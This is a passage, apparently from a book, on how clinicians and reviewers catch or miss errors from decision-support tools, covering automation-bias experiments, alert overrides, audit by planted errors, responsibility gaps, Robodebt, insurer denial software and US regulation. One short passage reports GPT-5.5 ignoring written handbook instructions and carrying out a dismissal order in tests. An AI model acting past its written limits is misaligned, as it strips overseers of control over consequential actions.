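Good records let a hospital explain a wrong recommendation afterwards, but the patient is better off if a nurse or doctor rejects it first. Human oversight depends on staff doing this, and some legal tests depend on whether a professional could review a recommendation independently. Experiments give less support than one might expect to the argument that explicit guidance helps people catch more of a tool's mistakes because they can read its logic.

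### What a reviewer can check

Suppose a triage tool suggests level 2 for a patient who looks well. If the suggestion comes from a rule about heart rate and blood pressure, the nurse can retake both readings and consider whether the rule suits this patient, whose heart rate may be high from running in from the car park. If the tool names the rule's source, someone can check whether the evidence covered children or pregnant women.

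A learned model usually gives only a number, such as a risk of deterioration. A nurse can check that the inputs are correct and ask how often similar warnings have been right. For example, about one in eleven of eCARTv5's moderate-risk warnings was right, but that rate doesn't show which of the eleven patients is in danger. The nurse's best reason to overrule the model is often information the model lacked, such as the location of the cardiac monitor in the labour-ward experiment.

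A language-model assistant can give reasons in ordinary sentences, sometimes with citations. A doctor can check these reasons against the patient's notes and the cited sources. But the assistant's visible reasoning, even when convincing, may not reflect how it reached its answer.

All these checks take time. A review of AI in medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), cites evidence that people defer to a tool more when its advice is harder to verify.

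### Visible models and overpriced apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people review a model's predictions better when they can see its logic. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

Some participants saw how the model worked, including that it added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. One version of the model used two facts about each apartment and another used eight, but both gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

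In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-fact model's workings guessed its predictions best. On ordinary apartments, though, they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box did. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

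The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the model's prediction, which was far too high. The apartment had no true price, but people who worked without a model gave lower estimates. People who could see how much the model added for bathrooms corrected its prediction less than people who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the model's workings also made larger errors. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, closely reproduced these results.

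The proposed reason is information overload. Someone busy with the model's arithmetic may not notice that three bathrooms is unusual for one bedroom. Participants' own guesses may also have contributed, because those who understood how the model worked had just predicted its high estimate and could still see that figure.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and seeing its workings no longer put them at a disadvantage. The fourth experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. The researchers dropped the initial estimates and randomly chose half the participants to see a message pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, seeing the model's workings again made people worse at correcting it. With the message, people corrected the model more, and seeing its workings no longer made a significant difference.

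These participants were members of the public using one simple model, so a specialist who knew which weights were implausible might do better. But later medical research suggests a similar pattern. According to Liu and colleagues, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

Seeing a model's logic is still useful to some people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments their model would get wrong because they had read its weights, and Caruana and colleagues found the asthma problem by reading theirs. An engineer with an afternoon to look for faults can use the whole model, but a nurse with two minutes and one patient probably needs a warning that the case is unusual. The researchers suggest hiding the workings until the user asks for them.

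### Mammograms with the wrong suggestion

Experts are vulnerable too. In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in breast images. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

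| Radiologists' experience | Number of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. It helped when the suggestion was wrong, but RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, got fewer than half of those mammograms right.

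The experiment probably overstates the harm in practice. A tool that is wrong 30% of the time would be a poor one, and ten correct suggestions in a row had encouraged the radiologists to trust it. As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the researchers also didn't compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI, so some of the mistakes might have happened without it.

In an eye-tracking study, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when an AI system missed a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that wrong advice can do harm by giving radiologists less chance to disagree with the tool.

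Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice, whoever gives it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. In the apartment experiments, relabelling the black box as a human expert also made no significant difference.

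A tool can still do more good than harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard breast screening. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. Most of the evidence of harm comes from small or artificial studies. They show that people often accept wrong advice, but a hospital also needs to know how often its own tool gives wrong advice.

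### Doctors given wrong advice by an assistant

Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The 44 participants diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

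*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians whose AI assistant gave error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose assistant gave flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. Consulting the assistant was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

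A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a possible remedy on 72 physicians. All of them could see six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the assistant's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each score was based on ratings from three language models from different families.

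The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, and a hospital could copy the method cheaply. But the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than errors that all language models tend to make. If the other models share a mistake, they could give it a green light and make physicians more likely to believe it.

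Every physician in both trials had AI advice, so neither trial shows how many would have made the same mistakes without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this in 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, but the doctors saw them in only some.

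When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. Attributing every shared error to the assistant would therefore include many mistakes that doctors make anyway. The 17-point gap was not statistically significant, so it is unclear from this study how much the assistant misled them.

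Overall, the assistant helped. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. The assistant's maker took part in the study, and the unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a real clinic.

There is less evidence from actual patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing a patient. The researchers couldn't reliably distinguish those specialists' notes from those of doctors who worked without it. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

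### Explanations and citations

Adding reasons to a bare recommendation might make it easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from images and short descriptions. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

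| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify errors. However, the table shows that the step-by-step advice was correct more often, which could more simply explain at least part of the gain. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who received little or no explanation.

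The researchers checked this by keeping only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. On those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. But this check excluded the cases where the formats differed most, and another analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning. So the format may matter, but the study doesn't show that reading the reasoning made doctors better at rejecting wrong advice.

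The ranked list was worst at helping people notice the tool's errors, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Perhaps seeing four alternatives made the first choice look as if it had already been compared with them and found better.

Citations give a reviewer something more definite to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called CORA that retrieves passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answer. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then read CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it and decided whether to change their own answer.

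The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought that a source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

But when CORA was wrong, a source that seemed to support it was dangerous. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did.

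Those numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign which answers would appear well supported. Physicians already inclined to switch may have read the source generously. Still, this could happen even to a careful reader, because a passage can support the assistant's sentence but concern a different kind of patient. The reviewer has to compare the source with both the answer and the patient.

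These results also limit how much we can expect from asking people to decide first, which seemed to help in the third apartment experiment. Every physician in this study recorded an answer before seeing CORA's, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct ones.

### Alerts that people dismiss

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice. The best-known example is doctors dismissing the alerts that appear when they prescribe a drug. These alerts are among the most explicit forms of decision support, usually triggered by a written rule that checks for an allergy, an interaction or an unsuitable dose. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

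Overriding an alert can be the right decision. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues reported that doctors treating outpatients overrode 52.6% of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged about half to be appropriate. The share ranged from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. A hospital that looked only at the overall override rate would miss this difference.

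Suppose that one alert in 20 matters. A doctor who dismisses every alert without reading it is right 95% of the time, and nothing in an ordinary day's work reveals the other 5%. Making the rule easier to read won't help much, because the doctor has stopped reading the alerts. The hospital has to remove the alerts that are seldom useful or add the missing exceptions to their rules. Explicit guidance has an advantage here, since someone can look up which rule causes the most overrides and edit it.

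Learned models can create the same problem. eCARTv5 raised fewer false alarms than the written score NEWS, but most of its warnings were still false.

Clinicians ignore alerts, but they also follow some wrong ones. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which incorrect alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. It cites another in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Telling staff to trust the tool less might therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

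Physicians using language models also reject correct advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians were wrong and CORA was right in 171 decisions, and the physicians did not adopt CORA's answer in 61 of them. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. A hospital that measures only how often staff accept wrong advice would miss these errors.

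### Telling people what to do or where to look

A tool can also point out that a decision needs care and leave the answer to the person. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues describe their chess experiment comparing these approaches. Chess suits such an experiment because computers play it far better than people, so researchers can use them to measure the quality of every move.

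About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games under three conditions. In some games, the computer showed them the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it told them only that the moment was critical (an "attention signal"). In the rest, they had no help.

Action signals produced the best moves at critical moments, but players took longer and made more mistakes on the moves that followed, when they had no further help. One player admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Attention signals improved the critical move less, but players also did better on the moves that followed. Both kinds of signal were better than no help.

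Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the best move for a strong game-playing computer depends on equally strong moves afterwards. A weaker player who follows the computer's advice may reach a position they don't know how to play. Similarly, even an excellent recommendation for an unusual treatment could leave a doctor facing side effects they have never managed.

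According to Poulidis and colleagues, attention signals gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of action signals, but weaker players gained less from them. A new nurse told only to "look again" may not know what to look for. There may also be no time to look, as in Poulidis and colleagues' example of a pilot who has to turn immediately to avoid a collision.

The chess advice was always highly accurate, so the experiment didn't test whether players noticed wrong advice. An attention signal gives the person no wrong answer to copy. But it can direct attention to the wrong place, and people may relax when no signal appears, as the radiologists seem to have done with cancers the AI missed. A tool that displays "check the kidney function before choosing a dose" can help an experienced doctor without choosing the dose, provided the hospital doesn't let the absence of a message count as an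 all-clear.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

A hospital can measure how well its staff catch a tool's errors by planting errors among the tool's recommendations and counting how many the staff catch. Airport security does the same when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Counting corrections in ordinary use isn't enough, because if staff change 2% of the recommendations, the tool might be right 98% of the time, or the staff might be missing most of its errors.

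In an invented example, reviewers correct 2% of a tool's ordinary recommendations. The hospital then mixes 200 deliberately wrong recommendations into their work, and they catch 80. Their catch rate is 80 / 200, or 40%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the 2% they correct is only 40% of the errors:

share of recommendations that are wrong = 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05

About 5% of the tool's recommendations are wrong, and reviewers miss the errors in 3% of all recommendations. In 10,000 recommendations, that means 500 errors, of which reviewers correct 200 and miss 300.

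The estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones, that reviewers don't know which errors are planted and don't work more carefully because of the test, and that all their ordinary corrections are justified. The 2% also has to exclude the planted cases and come from the same kind of work and the same period as the test.

The first assumption matters most. If the planted errors are obvious and reviewers catch only 20% of the real ones, 10% of all recommendations are wrong and 8% are errors that reviewers miss. The hospital can reduce this problem by planting copies of mistakes the tool has made, with the patients' details changed. But it knows about those mistakes because somebody noticed them, so even they may be easier to spot than average.

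Unjustified corrections have the opposite effect. If a quarter of the corrections changed a good recommendation into a bad one, the reviewers caught real errors in only 1.5% of recommendations. The estimate then falls to 3.75% wrong and 2.25% missed, but the reviewers have introduced errors into another 0.5%. The hospital should therefore have someone check a sample of the corrections, and include some difficult cases where the tool is known to be right.

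With 200 planted errors, chance also gives the 40% catch rate a margin of error of about 7 percentage points each way. That alone means the share of errors getting through could be from about 2.3% to 4%. With only 20 planted errors, the result would be too uncertain to be much use for decisions such as whether to give the tool more authority.

The hospital also has to keep planted errors from affecting patients. It can use imaginary patients or old records, or have the software reveal the error as soon as the reviewer responds and block any order based on it. A reviewer who approves a tenfold overdose then learns of the mistake within seconds, which seldom happens in ordinary work.

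## Who answers for a wrong recommendation

The software can cancel a planted overdose that a reviewer approves, but after a real one, the patient's family will want someone to explain it, correct it and pay for the harm. The reviewer is the easiest person to find because their name is on the order. But other people's decisions also led to the overdose, and the way they built the tool affects how easily anyone can trace those decisions later.

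### From the order back to a decision

Suppose a triage tool suggests level 3 for a patient who is having a heart attack, and the nurse accepts the suggestion. An investigator could look for a decision in five places.

| Party | What they decided, if the tool uses written rules | What they decided, if the tool is a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The condition and the level it leads to | How to triage each past patient, without stating a rule |
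| Supplier of data | Which codes and measurements the rule receives | Which records to hand over, and what those records omit |
| Developer | How to turn the expert's words into code | What to predict, which cases to include, which tests to require |
| Hospital | Whether to adopt the rule, and for which patients | Whether to adopt the model, and how many missed emergencies to tolerate |
| Nurse | Whether to accept this suggestion | Whether to accept this suggestion |

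The written rule has the advantage in the first row, but only if somebody recorded its author. The Boston hospital never learned who had added two empty conditions to its rule on blood lead tests, or why.

Nobody decided that the learned model should place patients like this one at level 3, but people decided to have it copy nurses' choices instead of predicting outcomes, and to release it after certain tests. Such decisions can matter more than any single rule, as the choice to predict costs did in the tool that underestimated Black patients' needs.

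A language-model assistant can ignore written instructions even when their author is known. When GPT-5.5 carried out the vice-president's dismissal order in the handbook tests, there was nothing wrong with the handbook. In a real company, the decision to let the assistant act without a check would be the one to question.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's behavior only if that person could predict and control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition, and so does an operator who ignores the manual. But a learning machine can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept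 that sometimes no one is responsible for what they do.

His argument is strongest for a machine that keeps learning while it acts alone. With most of the medical tools described so far, the maker freezes the model before release, and a person decides whether to follow its recommendation. The maker still can't predict the model's answer for every patient, but can measure how often it misses a heart attack and decide whether that rate is acceptable.

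People choose an AI system's data, target and use. The ethicist Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap opens only if people design machines, and the rules about who answers for them, in a way that allows one. The law already deals with unpredictable behaviour in other settings. For example, an employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake even if the employer didn't foresee it.

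This reply works better for compensation than for blame. A developer could use good data, choose a sensible target and test carefully, and the model could still miss one patient's heart attack. The developer's insurer can pay, but it's hard to say anyone did wrong. The same can happen with written rules. In a program as large as MYCIN, a bad recommendation could come from a combination of rules that no single author had foreseen.

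In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the operators, but a light on their control panel had misled them. It showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open.

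The triage nurse is in a similar position, with a couple of minutes, a busy waiting room and no way to see how the tool reached level 3. Since a wrong suggestion can mislead even very experienced radiologists, it seems unfair to treat a nurse's failure to overrule a tool as the main cause of the harm. It is also ineffective, because disciplining the nurse does not stop the tool from misleading the next one.

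### Robodebt's simple division

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how little a readable rule can help the people it harms. The welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply better evidence, the software divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that much every fortnight.

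Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights while truthfully reporting no income. Their yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count that A$1,000 as undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits and raise a debt for the supposed overpayment.

Entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so an average couldn't prove a debt. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation. The scheme began the next year anyway and continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was invalid. The court later said the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

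Anyone who knew about the division by 26 could see the flaw, and critics pointed it out publicly within months of the scheme's expansion in 2016. But the people who received the letters had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips from years earlier, and many didn't know how the agency had calculated it. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that such debts had no legal basis. The government didn't appeal. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped only the person who brought the case.

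A good deal of accountability eventually followed. The government repaid the money and settled a class action for A$112 million, then agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, reported in 2023 on what ministers and officials had known. In 2024, the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times in total.

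The rule's simplicity probably made that investigation easier. Nobody could argue that the software had learned averaging from old records, so the inquiry could concentrate on who had proposed averaging and who had disregarded the legal advice. But by then people had spent years paying debts they didn't owe.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna uses a tool called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It relies on a written list pairing certain tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers them necessary. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that when the codes on a claim didn't match the list, the software set the claim aside for denial, and a company doctor could sign off on a whole batch without opening the patients' files.

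ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, whereas spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is simple sorting software that doesn't use AI, that it covers common, low-cost procedures, and that nobody goes without care because of it, since the review happens after treatment. The description of the software seems fair, but it doesn't address the complaint that no doctor considered the patient. A denial after treatment can also leave the patient with the bill.

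Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case and let the rest continue. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna's use of PxDx broke that promise. The ruling didn't settle whether the allegations are true. Cigna was still fighting the case, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers.

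Somebody wrote the PxDx list, so in principle a patient could ask why it omitted a test for a given diagnosis. But the doctor who signed the denial may not have known the answer. Such a signature gives the company a person to point to without adding any judgement to the decision, which makes it a routine form of what Elish calls a crumple zone.

In a Medicare pilot called WISeR, private companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The pilot gives some idea of what happens when people do read the cases. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Assuming the clinicians reversed none of the AI's approvals, they approved 58% of the requests it hadn't (22 of every 38).

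That result raises concerns about the AI, but it shows that the reviewers had real influence. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over failings such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The public learned about them only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records.

### UnitedHealth's forecast and its target

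UnitedHealth's tool nH Predict is much closer to learning from observation. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that it compares a patient with a database of about six million others and forecasts how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

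Such a forecast also has the weakness of any tool that learns from past decisions. If some earlier patients went home because their insurer had stopped paying, the records make their short stays look like normal recoveries.

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth reversed about 90% of these denials when patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure covers only the appealed denials, so it is not the tool's overall error rate, though people often quote it as one. Out of 10,000 denials, these figures imply 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 9,980, and patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. Even so, a company that reverses nine in ten appealed denials has good reason to check a random sample of the rest.

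UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit and denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The company describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and caregivers what help a patient may need, and says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

A target for staff makes that account harder to accept. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool, aimed in 2023 to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, which leaves employees little room to treat the forecast as a guide.

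This supports the reply to Matthias. Even if nobody can explain why the model forecast 19 days for a particular patient, a manager approved the target, and a court can ask that manager why without examining the model. But the patient still isn't given a reason he can dispute. If the rule were that rehabilitation ends once a patient can climb stairs, his family could challenge the decision by showing that he can't, but it is much harder to challenge a forecast based on his resemblance to other patients.

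In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge let the claims about breach of contract and good faith continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, whether a person really decided matters much more than whether the software used written rules or learned ones. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

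### A basis that a clinician can review

American law on clinical software also puts a lot of weight on the person who decides. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain how the FDA now interprets the exemption, in guidance that it published in January 2026. The software has to meet four conditions:

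- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, certain test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations, and doesn't replace or direct the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

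For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the developer state the software's purpose, its intended users and the information it needs. The developer should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works in general, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical validation. The output should include relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even if the developer considers it proprietary.

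A learned model can therefore qualify even if it can't be read like a rule. A summary of the method and its test results doesn't explain why the model rated a particular patient as high-risk, but it can help the doctor judge how far to trust the rating.

The urgency of a prediction can matter more than the method behind it, because automation bias gets worse when there's no time to think. Faruq and Deoras give the example of software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against it. If the same software predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours, it fails the fourth condition and the FDA regulates it. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is also a device, and nothing in that example depends on whether a model or a written score triggers the alarm.

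The FDA has relaxed its approach to tools that give a single answer. These tools fail the third condition, which the FDA reads as covering only lists of options. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, which is close to what MYCIN did.

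The fourth condition is weak because it concerns what the software is intended to make possible. A developer can meet it with a good description, without measuring whether doctors catch the tool's mistakes. The FDA does warn against overloading users with information, which is consistent with the apartment experiments. Still, a doctor who follows bad advice from an exempt tool is in a poor position, because the exemption assumes the doctor could have checked it.

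### Labels for two kinds of tool

Another American agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), had required developers to disclose some of the same information. ONC certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Its HTI-1 rule, which took effect in March 2024, set different duties for each of the two ways of building a tool.

HTI-1 defined a predictive tool as one that used algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data". DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that the definition didn't depend on the tool's risk or intended use. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* explains that an evidence-based tool was a non-predictive one that appeared in a clinician's normal work to inform a decision about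 care. Most of the written reminders in Boston would presumably have counted as evidence-based.

Certified software had to let users see a set of facts about each tool, called source attributes. For an evidence-based tool, these were roughly what an investigator would want to know about a rule. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they included the published source of the advice, the developer, the funder, the date of the last revision, and whether the tool used certain patient data, such as demographics.

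A predictive tool has no publication that justifies each recommendation, so the rule required other evidence. Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation by Imposing Requirements for Predictive Decision Support* counts 31 attributes in nine categories, covering matters such as the training data, measured performance and plans for updates. Developers also had to analyse and reduce their tools' risks. A hospital could have used the attributes to check whether a developer had tested a model on patients like its own, but not to explain a single recommendation.

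The requirements had applied for less than two years when ONC published a new rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, it removes the source attributes for both kinds of tool and the risk-management duty for predictive ones. The change affects written rules more than talk of AI "model cards" suggests. Certified software had needed to show the source of evidence-based advice since ONC's 2012 requirements, according to the agency's history in the Federal Register (2025). National Law Review reports that the software must still support feedback on evidence-based tools.

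### ONC's reasons and the objections

ONC's main reason is that few people used the labels. Developers told the agency that most clinical users didn't engage with them. Nonalgorithmic lists two further reasons: compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the health department estimates the savings from all of HTI-5, which also removes 14 certification criteria, at $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health-record software, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

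Nonalgorithmic reports that most commenters wanted to keep the labels. The American Hospital Association was among those who objected to removing them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Some pointed out that the labels were mainly for the people who choose, buy and monitor a hospital's software. This is a good objection, because a hospital committee can use the label before it buys a tool and again when the tool begins to fail, though a doctor on a night shift won't read about training data.

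Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians also objected that the change leaves them to vet AI themselves. Commenters warned more generally that developers might start charging extra for functions HTI-5 no longer requires. ONC answered that customers probably pay for those functions already, and that a separate charge would at least let them see the price. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) adds that ONC expects developers to invest their savings rather than cut prices. A large hospital group can use its contracts to demand the information developers used to have to provide, but a small rural hospital may not have the lawyers or bargaining power to do so.

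ONC's reliance on other regulators is only partly convincing. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review because a professional can supposedly check the basis for their output. A developer who wants that exemption still has reason to describe the tool's data and validation, so some of the lost information may remain available, but disclosing it is only recommended.

The rule against discrimination requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. But the developer has the information about which traits a tool uses. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) promoted the labels as a help with this rule and urged clinicians to tell their developers, "show me the source attributes!"

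ONC may address AI oversight again in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026. Until it does, a hospital that wants to know what is in a tool has to ask for that information in the contract.

### Limits on insurers' software

The FDA's test protects patients from bad medical advice but does little about insurers that refuse to pay. Medicare and several states have made rules on such refusals.

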